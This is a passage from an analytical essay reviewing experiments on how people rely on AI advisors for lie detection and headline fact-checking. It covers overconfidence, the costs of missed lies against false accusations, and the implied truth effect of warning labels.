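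It isn't clear whether the game-show participants were selective in this way. With the opaque poor advisor, they gave up 33 right answers and corrected 12 mistakes. If they found all five transcripts equally hard, they followed the advisor in 30% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, and in 19% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. The same assumption gives 27% and 39% for the good advisor. It would be strange for people to follow the good advisor more often when it was right but the poor advisor more often when it was wrong. They probably also found the transcripts that GPT-4 got right easier. If about 65 of the 91 people solved the one transcript that the poor advisor got right, the totals fit participants following it in 46% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong.

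#### Shared evidence

When a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, but the gap between their accuracies stays the same, and so does the formula's answer. Shared evidence lowers accuracy when people combine the AI's view with their own as if the two were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose the clerk estimates the true cost of the damage from ten equally informative details, and a program uses only five of the same details, so its estimate adds no new information. If the clerk averages the two estimates and gives the program's half as much weight as their own, those five details count twice as much as the other five, and the clerk's average squared error rises by 11%.

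Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of AI help equals the value of the new information it brings minus a penalty for using it badly, so advice does harm when the penalty is larger. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly could never do worse with advice than without it, even from a weak advisor. In the formula, by contrast, a less accurate advisor always does harm, because the formula describes people who choose between two answers without knowing which is better.

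#### Cases that differ in difficulty

The effect of advice can also depend on which cases people follow it in, which average accuracies don't show. Suppose the clerk is right on 70% of easy claims and 40% of hard ones, and the program is right on 55% of both. If there are equally many of each, the clerk and the program both average 55%, so the formula predicts no change. But if the clerk follows the program in half of their disagreements on hard claims, and never on easy ones, the clerk's overall accuracy rises by nearly four points. If the program were instead right on 80% of easy claims and 30% of hard ones, the same habit would lower the clerk's accuracy by 2.5 points. Participants in the experiment switched more on transcripts they found difficult, which may have contributed to the odd results for the middling advisor.

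#### Conversation

The formula applies to an advisor that gives only a verdict. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, the people were right 55.5% of the time and one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 39% of the time. Talking to this model raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points, although by the formula it should have lowered it. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

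Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not ask questions about it. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. The clerk's marker is also fixed advice that can't be questioned. A chatbot that discusses the claim might do less harm, but the result from physics may not carry over to lie detection, because arguments about physics are easier to check than arguments about whether a stranger is lying.

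#### Less effort

Finally, the formula treats unaided accuracy as fixed, but people may try less hard when they know advice is available. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which an AI perfectly identifies the severe cases of an illness. Doctors with access to the AI stop ordering further tests, and the quality of their treatment decisions falls by 17.6%, although the savings on testing outweigh this loss. The clerk might likewise stop phoning the garage. The game-show experiment could not detect this harm, because participants gave their own answers before they knew about the AI.

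### Formal measures of reliance

Researchers disagree about which number best measures reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the follow rate, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses the share of all decisions that the advice changes, which is also what the game show's switch rates measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agree.

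A follow rate does not show whether following was wise. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people's scores with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser who knows, for each case, which answer is more likely to be right.
- The third score is that of an ideal chooser who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but does so in the best cases.

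The difference between the benchmark and the third score is what people lose by following advice too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The difference between the third score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, or what people lose by following advice in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions from the same older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann used. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this did little harm. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them its overall accuracy might not have helped much. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have scored nearly as well as choosing ideally when to follow it. Raees and Papangelis would still call always following it compliance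 rather than appropriate reliance.

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people couldn't tell right advice from wrong well enough and followed advice too rarely overall. They propose hiding the AI's answer from the first person and having a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. But it depends on the second person being good at the task. With fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51.1% of the time, this method did worse than advice in three comparisons where the AI also explained its answers.

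*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers true-or-false questions on which a person and an AI each give a well-calibrated probability. It proves that any fixed rule for combining the two, unless it essentially always defers to the same one, will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of them, so a rule that works for one set of claims can fail on another.

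The published results of the game-show experiment are enough to calculate Guo and colleagues' baseline, but not their other two scores. With the opaque poor advisor, the better policy was to ignore it, and users were 4.6 percentage points less accurate than if they had done so. With the opaque good advisor, the better policy was to follow it every time, which would have made users right 60% of the time. They were right 47.9% of the time, a shortfall of 12.1 points. Measured this way, under-reliance on the good advisor lowered accuracy more than twice as much as over-reliance on the poor one.

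## Why people follow an advisor whose accuracy they cannot see

Users of an opaque advisor have to guess how accurate the AI is and how far to trust their own judgement. In the game-show experiment, participants in every group overrated their own judgement on average, and those with poor or middling opaque advisors also overrated the AI.

### What participants expected of the AI

Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided giving the AI human features, which can inflate trust. At the end of the session, they asked participants how many of the AI's five picks had been correct. The correct number was one for the poor advisor, two for the middling one and three for the good one. Participants who had not been told the AI's accuracy gave average answers of 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 respectively, and the median answer was three in every group.

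Participants who answered "three out of five" may not have held much of a belief about the AI's accuracy, since someone with no idea would probably pick two or three on a scale from zero to five. But the average across the three groups was 2.8 out of five, or 56%, which is also GPT-4's accuracy on the full pool of 132 transcripts. Participants couldn't have known this, so the match is probably luck. Still, their expectation was about right for the AI in general, though wrong for the five picks shown to users of the poor advisor.

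Among people who didn't know the advisor's accuracy, those who believed more of its picks were correct switched more often. Each extra pick they believed correct went with an increase of 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points in switching, depending on how the analysis measures confidence and difficulty. Someone who thought all five picks were right would switch in roughly 17 to 21 more decisions out of 100 than someone who thought only one was. Confidence mattered about as much. A typical difference between two people's expectations (1.2 picks) went with a difference of about five percentage points in switching, and a typical difference in confidence (24 points) went with about seven. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) likewise found that beliefs about a lie-detection algorithm affected whether people asked for its verdict.

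Bhattacharya and colleagues write in their introduction that overly high expectations "entirely" drive undue reliance on poor opaque advisors. In their discussion they write "primarily", which is closer to what a correlation can support. The link could also run the other way, because the question came last and a person who has just taken the AI's answer four times has a reason to say that the AI is good.

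### Asking for the estimate first

In the smaller version of the experiment, which was meant to address this problem, participants gave their estimate before seeing any picks and were paid if it was correct. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of answers between this version and the main experiment, and concluded that neither the timing nor the payment mattered much.

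On average, people who answered first expected about 3.2 correct picks, compared with 2.8 among people who answered last. A t-test on the published figures shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The payment may have made people think harder, or they may have lowered their opinion of the AI after seeing it disagree with them. The gap was largest for the poor advisor (3.3 against 2.7) and smallest for the good one (3.0 against 2.9). People may have been able to infer a little about the quality of the picks from the picks themselves, but this pattern could be chance.

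When asked first, people also switched more often with the opaque poor advisor, in 30.7% of decisions compared with 21.5% in the main experiment. Switching rates hardly changed with the middling and good advisors. The higher expectations account for only about three of the nine extra percentage points. The rest may reflect a wish to be consistent, or chance.

### Overconfidence

Overrating an AI should lead people to follow it too much, and overrating themselves should lead them to follow it too little. Participants in the game-show experiment overrated both the AI and themselves. They rated their own picks 60% to 66% likely to be right, depending on the group, but only about 35% were right. On average, they also placed themselves in the second-best quarter of participants.

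Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers measured it. The confidence slider started at 50, well above the 33% accuracy expected from guessing, so anyone who left it alone counted as overconfident. The penalty for overconfidence was also small. Someone who was right 35% of the time and always reported 62% lost only about seven cents in expected pay.

Other studies of lie detection have found the same thing. In *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had people record 30-second videos containing a true or a false statement, then paid others to judge which statements were true. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues' summary, the viewers were not very good at this and were significantly overconfident.

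In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, participants compared themselves with the lie-detection program on a scale from 1 (the program is better) to 10 (I am better). The average rating was 6.5 among people who knew that the program was right 54% of the time, and 6.0, still slightly above the midpoint of 5.5, among those who knew that it was right 89% of the time. Vanity can't fully explain these ratings, because participants rated the average human just as highly against the program. People who favoured themselves more tended to give verdicts further from the program's (a correlation of 0.34), but they gave these ratings after the task and may have been justifying what they had done.

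#### How people can overrate both

People may overestimate both their own ability to spot a liar and a machine's because they underestimate how hard the task is. Loconte and colleagues' participants rated its difficulty at only 3.6 out of 10, although people usually get barely more than half of such judgements right.

The decision depends on how the two guesses compare. The table shows the averages for the three groups that did not know the AI's accuracy.

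| Advisor | Own accuracy, believed | Own accuracy, actual | AI's accuracy, believed | AI's accuracy, actual | AI minus self, believed | AI minus self, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 65% | 30% | 54% | 20% | −11 | −10 |
| Middling | 66% | 40% | 56% | 40% | −9 | 0 |
| Good | 60% | 37% | 58% | 60% | −3 | +23 |

Users of the poor advisor overrated their own accuracy and the AI's by about the same amount, so they judged the gap between the two almost correctly. On average they believed the AI was 11 points less accurate than they were, and the actual gap was 10 points. They still lost accuracy because they tended to follow the AI when their confidence was low. This advisor was right less often than a random guess would be, so even a user who was only guessing should have kept their own answer.

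Users of the good advisor estimated the AI's accuracy about correctly but overestimated their own. They thought the AI was slightly less accurate than they were, when it was 23 points more accurate, which helps explain why they gained less than half of the available benefit.

Overconfidence therefore reduced both the harm from the poor advisor and the benefit from the good one. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, participants would have followed every advisor every time if they had known their own accuracy but still expected the AI to be right a little over half the time. The poor advisor would then have lowered their accuracy by 10 points instead of 4.6, and the good one would have raised it by 23 instead of 10.4. Teaching people how bad they are at detecting lies, without also telling them how accurate their AI is, could roughly double both the harm and the benefit.

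### Equal advice under different labels

If people act on expectations, they should treat equally good advice differently depending on who they think gave it. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) tested this with students at the University of Osaka. The first 87 took part in 2023 and 2024, and a February 2026 revision of the paper adds 133 from 2025.

Students tried to detect machine-written text, a task related to lie detection but different from it, because knowing whether a human or a machine wrote a sentence doesn't tell you whether it is true. Each student read 30 short news articles in Japanese. Ten came from Wikinews, ten from GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), and ten began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. For each article, the student estimated what percentage a human had written, saw an advisor's estimate, and could then revise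 their own. In the first sessions, the advisor was either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or another student in the same session. Students earned up to 2,300 yen for the accuracy of one estimate drawn at random from their 60 initial and final estimates.

Before any advice, the students in these sessions scored 70.8% on average, meaning that their estimates missed the true percentage by about 29 points on average. Someone who answered "50" every time would have scored 60.3%. People score much lower on yes-or-no tests, where the score is the share of correct answers. They average 55.5% for fakes of all kinds and 52% for text, according to a meta-analysis of 56 papers (Diel and colleagues, 2024) that Fu and Hanaki cite.

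ChatGPT's advice scored 72.1% and fellow students' advice 71.9%, but the students relied much more on ChatGPT's. Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by how far a person moved towards the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.59 for ChatGPT's estimates and 0.33 for fellow students'. When students revised an estimate, they adopted ChatGPT's exact number 18% of the time and a fellow student's 4% of the time.

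The quality of the advice had much less influence than its source. Across all 220 students, an estimate 50 points closer to the truth got only about 0.06 more weight, while advice from ChatGPT in the first sessions got 0.27 more than advice from a peer. People seem to have had only a slight sense of when advice was good.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki added estimates from 11 academic linguists. Student participants gave these a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's estimates that year and 0.32 for those of students from earlier sessions. The linguists' estimates scored about 69%, three points below ChatGPT's, though the linguists were not paid for accuracy. The participants gave the most weight that year to the least accurate source, presumably because they expected linguistics professors to be good at the task.

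Their accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.7% even though the advice was slightly worse than their own first estimates. When the answer is a number, a person can move partway toward the advice, and an estimate that is too high partly cancels one that is too low. People could not compromise this way in the game show, and they cannot when deciding whether to pay or refuse an insurance claim.

This also casts some doubt on Fu and Hanaki's explanation of why ChatGPT helped more than peers did in the first sessions (a gain of 3.1 points against 1.4). They credit the better quality of its advice, but the average quality differed by only 0.2 points, and students who gave peers' advice a weight of 0.33 were probably missing much of the benefit of averaging. If so, an exaggerated belief in ChatGPT helped students by leading them to give its advice more weight.

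#### Beliefs stated before the advice

Fu and Hanaki also asked students whether generative AI or humans would be more accurate at the task. Students who chose AI gave ChatGPT's estimates about 0.18 more weight in the first sessions than those who chose humans or were unsure, and about 0.22 more in 2025. The 2025 figure is more useful because those students answered before doing the task, so they could not have been justifying their earlier reliance on ChatGPT. This makes it more likely that expectations also influenced switching in the game show, where the main experiment asked about expectations last.

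Answers to the same question did not predict how much students relied on the linguists. Students who trusted humans over AI gave the linguists no extra weight, perhaps because the word "humans" made them think of people like themselves.

### Have expectations risen since 2024?

The Osaka students give little sign that people rely on AI more as they use it more. Those who received ChatGPT's advice used ChatGPT on 1.2 days a week in November 2023, 2.1 days in October 2024 and 3.0 days in October 2025. The weight they gave its advice rose between the first two dates and then fell, and the 2025 level is not significantly different from the 2023 one. Beliefs about whether AI or humans would do better did not change significantly either, and frequent users did not give ChatGPT's advice noticeably more weight than occasional users did.

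Fu and Hanaki think the drop in 2025 mainly reflects changing opinions of AI, but they also moved the belief question to the start that year, so they can't separate the two explanations. In the game show, asking the question first was associated with more reliance on the poor advisor, so if asking it first caused the drop in Osaka, it had the opposite effect there.

Loconte and colleagues' results, published in December 2025, also show that people were not greatly in awe of AI, since they rated themselves equal to a program that was right 89% of the time. But neither study measured how often people expect an opaque lie detector to be right, so we can't tell from them whether the game show's average of 56% still holds.

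### Why experience corrects little

Even after long use, a person can notice that an advisor is poor only by finding out who was lying. The Osaka students worked through 30 articles but saw their results only at the end, and the weight they gave to advice did not change significantly between the first ten articles and the last ten, whatever its source. Their own first estimates did improve, which Fu and Hanaki call learning, but everyone read the articles in the same order, so the later ones may just have been easier.

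The insurance clerk is not much better off. If the program labels an exaggerated claim honest and the clerk pays it, the driver has no reason to admit the lie and the file is closed. A driver whose honest claim the clerk rejects is likely to complain. The clerk will therefore hear about some of the program's false accusations but almost none of the lies it missed, and may conclude that it flags too many claims when it actually flags too few.

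A clerk who doesn't know which claims are true can only judge the program by comparing its verdicts with their own. This comparison reveals almost nothing when the clerk is close to guessing. Suppose the clerk is right 54% of the time and the program's mistakes are unrelated to the clerk's. A program that is right on 70% of claims will agree with the clerk on 51.6% of them, and one that is right on 45% will agree on 49.6%. To tell the two programs apart, the clerk would have to notice a difference of two claims in every hundred. An overconfident clerk will also tend to count each disagreement as the program's mistake, and so underrate a good program.

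People can learn from their judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right. The judges on *To Tell the Truth* found out who the real person was at the end of every round. Banerjee, Ghosh and Hazra (2023) found in *Experience, Learning and the Detection of Deception* that judges who appeared repeatedly got better at identifying that person. However, these judges were learning about contestants and had no advisor to assess.

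Even with reliable feedback, the time it takes to notice a bad advisor depends on how bad it is. If a clerk expects a program to be right 54% of the time and it is right only 20% of the time, about 15 checked claims would usually be enough to detect the gap (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, a common standard). If the program is right 45% of the time, the clerk would need about 240, which would take more than four and a half years at one checked claim a week.

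## Missed lies and false accusations

A clerk who checked 240 claims would learn how often the program is right, but not whether its mistakes are missed lies or false accusations. This didn't matter in the game show, because every wrong pick was both. But the clerk judges claims one at a time, so of two equally accurate programs, one could mostly miss lies while the other mostly accuses honest people.

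### One thousand statements, one hundred lies

Suppose the clerk judges 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and does as well as the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, who catches 47% of lies and clears 61% of truths. The clerk then catches 47 lies and misses 53, and clears 549 honest people and falsely accuses 351. That makes 596 correct judgments, or 59.6%. If half the statements were lies, the same clerk would score 54%. The clerk is equally skilled in both cases, but scores higher when truths are more common because people judge truths more accurately than lies.

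The table compares the clerk with two programs that need no skill at all.

| Who decides | Missed lies | False accusations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 53 | 351 | 59.6% |
| Program that calls everything true | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Program that calls everything a lie | 0 | 900 | 10% |

The program that labels every statement true is 30 points more accurate than the clerk, so it is a good advisor by the definition used so far, but a clerk who always followed it would miss every lie.

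The clerk's own accusations aren't worth much either. Of the 398 people the clerk accuses, 47 are lying, or 12%, and accusing people at random would be right 10% of the time. (The example assumes that the clerk accuses as readily when one statement in ten is a lie as Bond and DePaulo's judges did when, usually, half were. Someone who knew that lies were rare would probably accuse fewer people and miss more lies.)

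Published comparisons of accuracy can also hide the difference between the two kinds of error. The second-person method of Berger and colleagues was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets. It also recognized more of the positive cases, such as cancerous moles, in all ten, but it correctly cleared more of the negative cases in only five.

### What each error costs

Whether the clerk or the lenient program is preferable depends on the cost of a missed lie (M) and of a false accusation (F). The clerk's mistakes cost 53M + 351F and the program's cost 100M, so the clerk is the better choice if

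**M / F > 351 / 47 ≈ 7.5**

The clerk catches 47 lies that the program would let through and accuses 351 honest people in the process. The clerk's approach is justified only if catching one lie is worth making about seven and a half false accusations.

If missed lies are expensive enough, rejecting every claim is also cheaper than relying on the clerk. That policy costs 900F, so the clerk beats it only while M / F is below 549 / 53, or about 10.4. For example, if an exaggerated claim costs the insurer $800 and wrongly doubting a driver costs $100 in checks and complaints, the clerk's mistakes cost $77,500, compared with $80,000 for approving everything and $90,000 for rejecting everything. Outside the range from 7.5 to 10.4, one of the two blanket policies is cheaper than the clerk's judgement. The range would shrink to the single value of 9 for a clerk who guessed, and it is narrow here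 because people are only slightly better than guessing.

The lower limit depends heavily on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. If half the statements are lies, the limit falls to 0.83, so the clerk is preferable to the lenient program even if a missed lie does slightly less harm than a false accusation. If one in a hundred is a lie, as may happen when an employer gives every applicant a polygraph test, the limit rises to 82, so the clerk is preferable only if a missed lie does more than 82 times as much harm as a false accusation.

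The person deciding may not suffer the harm from these errors. An insurer pays for a missed lie, but the driver suffers much of the harm from a false accusation.

### A program that made people accuse more

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which accusations cost someone else money. The researchers asked 986 people to describe something they really planned to do the following weekend, and then to invent a plan, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. Two of the statements describe a trip to Disney World. In one, which was made up, the writer worries about ice storms shutting the airport in North Carolina. In the other, the writer looks forward to the food and a favourite ride at Epcot.

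The researchers trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell true plans from invented ones. It correctly classified 66.9% of the test statements, none of which it had trained on. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, knowing that half of all statements were lies. They earned 50p for a right answer, and the writer was guaranteed the bonus only if the judge did not accuse them of lying. Judges who could use the program read that it was "state-of-the-art", but not how often it was right, so it was an opaque advisor.

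The judges were in four groups of 510. The first group had no program. The second saw the program's verdict without asking for it. The third could buy the verdict for 5p, and 31% did. The fourth got the same offer, but the 32% who accepted learned that the verdict was unavailable and got their money back. The table also includes the program's own results. The error counts are calculated from the rates in the supplement to von Schenk and colleagues' paper.

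| Group | Share accused | Missed lies (of 255) | False accusations (of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 19.2% | 215 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict offered, then withheld | 23.1% | 200 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Verdict for sale | 31.8% | 172 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Verdict shown to all | 30.4% | 161 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Program alone | 63.9% | 49 | 120 | 66.9% |

Without the program, people accused only 19% of writers and caught 40 of 255 lies (16%). That rate is far below the 47% in Bond and DePaulo's data, perhaps because an accusation here took money from a stranger.

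Showing everyone the program's verdict helped people catch 54 more lies with only three more false accusations, and raised accuracy by ten percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, because the group without the program scored slightly below 50%, most likely by bad luck. Measured from 50%, the gain is 6.5 points.

When people had to buy the verdict, accuracy was only 4.3 points higher than without the program, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.17). *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports no improvement in accuracy and attributes this to the small number of buyers. That result applies only to the group that had to pay. People in this group still missed 43 fewer lies and made 21 more false accusations, and both changes are significant.

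#### Who acts on a "lie" verdict

Among people who had asked for the program's verdict, 85% accused the writer of lying after a "lie" verdict, and 6% did after a "truth" verdict. Among those who saw the verdict without asking, the figures were 40% and 13%.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who don't ask for a verdict also ignore it when they see it. The accusation rates are consistent with this. If 31% of people accuse 85% of the time after a "lie" verdict, and the other 69% accuse 20% of the time whatever the verdict, the average is 40%. A greater tendency to accuse among those who asked does not fully explain their 85% rate. In the group whose verdicts never arrived, those who had asked accused 28% of writers and the rest accused 21%, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.07).

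People who rated the program further above the average person were more likely to ask for its verdict, by about six percentage points for a typical difference in rating. How guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people consult a program mainly to shift the blame.

The researchers also found that people shown the program's verdict without asking for it went along with 87% of "truth" verdicts and 40% of "lie" verdicts. They concluded that people follow advice more readily when it doesn't require an accusation. But people without any program already judged 81% of statements true, so most of those who went along with a "truth" verdict would have said "true" anyway. Assuming that people would otherwise have accused 19% of writers, whichever verdict they were shown, the two verdicts differed little in how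 often they changed minds. A "lie" verdict changed the minds of about a quarter of those who would have said "true", and a "truth" verdict changed the minds of about a third of those who would have said "lie".

#### The same program where lies are rare

The program catches 81% of lies but recognizes only 53% of truths, so it is more accurate when lies are common. Half the statements in the experiment were lies, and its accuracy was 67%. Lies are rarer among the clerk's 1,000 statements, where the program would miss 19 lies and accuse 424 honest people. Its accuracy there would be 56%, below the clerk's 59.6%. It is more accurate than the clerk only if more than about 19% of statements are lies. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 67% accuracy for a program that would be a poor advisor to the clerk.

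The judges' own error rates give a similar warning. If they behaved the same way with 100 lies among 1,000 statements, putting the verdict on sale would lead to 17 fewer missed lies and 74 more false accusations, and accuracy would fall by nearly six points. Showing the verdict to everyone would lead to 21 fewer missed lies and 11 more false accusations. (The gap in false accusations between these two groups may be partly luck, at p = 0.07.)

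### Chatbots that check headlines

People make two similar errors with news headlines, believing false ones and doubting true ones, although a headline can be false without anyone having lied. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, the reverse of the usual truth bias.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, and others also saw what ChatGPT 3.5 had replied when the researchers asked whether each one was likely to be true.

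| Headlines | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines and 15% of the true ones. Its replies did not help people tell the two apart. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed shrank by 4.5 points, which is not statistically significant.

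Six of the 40 headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of harm. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT marked false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The other 34 seem to have made little difference, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief for the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly marked false. Its false accusations therefore misled people, while its correct ones did not measurably help them. However, the 12.75-point fall comes from only four headlines and the 9.12-point rise from two, so a different set might have given different numbers.

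Fact-checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true headlines. This is weak evidence about whether people trust humans more than machines, because the human checks stated plainly whether each headline was true, whereas ChatGPT gave the right answer for only 21 of 40. The researchers also collected the data on human checks a year later, at reviewers' request.

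When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's reply, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly marked false. The replies may not have caused this, because people may have chosen to see them for headlines they already believed and then kept their opinion.

#### A newer model with web search

ChatGPT 3.5 often failed on true headlines because it had no information about recent events. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers set up one chatbot to lean left and another to lean right. Depending on the chatbot and the experiment, 80% to 91% of verdicts on true headlines and 85% to 91% of verdicts on false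 headlines were correct.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's correct verdicts now helped people judge headlines, but its wrong ones still misled them. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about as much as correctly calling it true raised trust. Researchers call this loss of trust in true information the tainted truth effect. Calling a false headline true did less damage, perhaps because the false headlines already looked doubtful. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference to these effects.

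A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, which contradicts the earlier result that ChatGPT's uncertainty raised belief in them. The difference in wording may explain this. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to write that something was possible but that it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support. When a chatbot searches the web and opens with "Unverifiable", a reader could infer that it looked for evidence and found none. If so, the phrasing of an advisor's "don't know" can push people towards either missed lies or false accusations.

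These experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from being asked again. The headlines the chatbots got wrong were also probably harder than the rest. Still, in both experiments, ratings shifted toward the chatbot's verdict after it was wrong, for both true and false headlines.

A warning may work better when it is attributed to AI. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), people scrolled through eight social media posts, half of them false. Warnings on the false posts made people trust those posts less, whether the warnings came from other users, the platform, fact-checkers or an AI tool, and the AI warnings worked slightly better than the rest. Only false posts carried warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mistaken AI warning would also do more damage than a mistaken human one.

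### Statements that carry no mark

Many detectors flag only suspected lies and leave everything else unmarked. Suppose the clerk's program flags 30 of the 100 lies and makes no false accusations. Of the 970 unmarked statements, 70 are lies, so the chance that an unmarked statement is a lie falls from 10% to 7.2%, and the clerk is right to trust it slightly more. But if the clerk thinks the program finds 90 of the 100 lies, they will estimate that chance at only 1.1%. They may then stop checking unmarked statements and miss lies they would have caught without the program.

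In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named and measured this gain in credibility. They showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

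The effects were larger in a second experiment with 1,568 people who said they sometimes shared political content. Three quarters of the false headlines now had "FALSE" stamped across the picture in red. People were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a stamp. With stamps, they were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Of these participants, 38% said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check, although the instructions explained that some had never been checked.

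Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they reach too few of the false statements. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about one third. Their results imply that warnings must reach at least 21% of false headlines to lower average belief in them and 32% to lower average sharing. These figures assume that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same regardless of how many are marked, but that effect probably shrinks when people see that the detector marks very few.

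The second experiment also tested a remedy in which three quarters of the true headlines were stamped "TRUE", so a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, lower than when no headlines were stamped. Willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, so the remedy harms honest statements that go unchecked.

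*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a similar pattern with a label that doesn't concern truth. In a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, some saw posts in which AI-made pictures carried the label "AI-Generated". Compared with people who saw no labels, they more often believed false claims next to unlabelled photographs, less often believed true claims next to labelled pictures, and were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. However, they were not measurably more likely to believe true claims next to unlabelled photographs, as would be expected if people simply took a missing label as a sign of truth. The effect may also depend on the kind of warning, because short corrections written by other social media users don't seem to affect belief in uncorrected posts.

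### Which poor advisors cause which error

The formula for the effect of advice applies separately to lies and truths. Missed lies rise if the advisor catches a smaller share of lies than the person does, and false accusations rise if it clears a smaller share of truths. The clerk catches 47% of lies and clears 61% of truths. The table shows the results for the 1,000 statements if the clerk follows each advisor in half of their disagreements.

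| Advisor | Missed lies | False accusations | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 351 | 59.6% |
| Calls everything true | 77 | 176 | 74.8% |
| Tosses a coin | 52 | 401 | 54.8% |
| Calls nine in ten people liars, at random | 32 | 581 | 38.8% |
| Catches 30% of lies, clears 40% of truths | 62 | 446 | 49.3% |
| Von Schenk and colleagues' program | 36 | 387 | 57.7% |

A lenient advisor leads to more missed lies, and so does a detector that flags only a few statements if people assume that unflagged statements are true. False accusations increase when the advisor is accusatory, as are some language models, which call most people liars. Only an advisor that is worse than the clerk at recognizing both lies and truths increases both errors. Advice based on a coin flip does almost all of its harm through false accusations, because half of its verdicts are "lie", whereas the clerk leans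 towards belief and accuses only 40% of people.

Where lies are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to how lenient a program is. A program that misses every lie can still be 90% accurate, whereas one less accurate than the clerk must make more than 404 mistakes in 1,000. At most 100 of those can be missed lies, so at least 305 are false accusations. The lenient program is also harder to detect, because the clerk seldom hears about missed lies.

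## How accurate AI lie detectors are, and how much of it people use

The average person judging single statements is right about 54% of the time, so an AI has to beat that figure to be a good advisor. Programs trained on labelled examples of truths and lies usually beat it, but general-purpose chatbots, which anyone can now ask about a suspicious message, mostly do not.

### Programs trained on truths and lies

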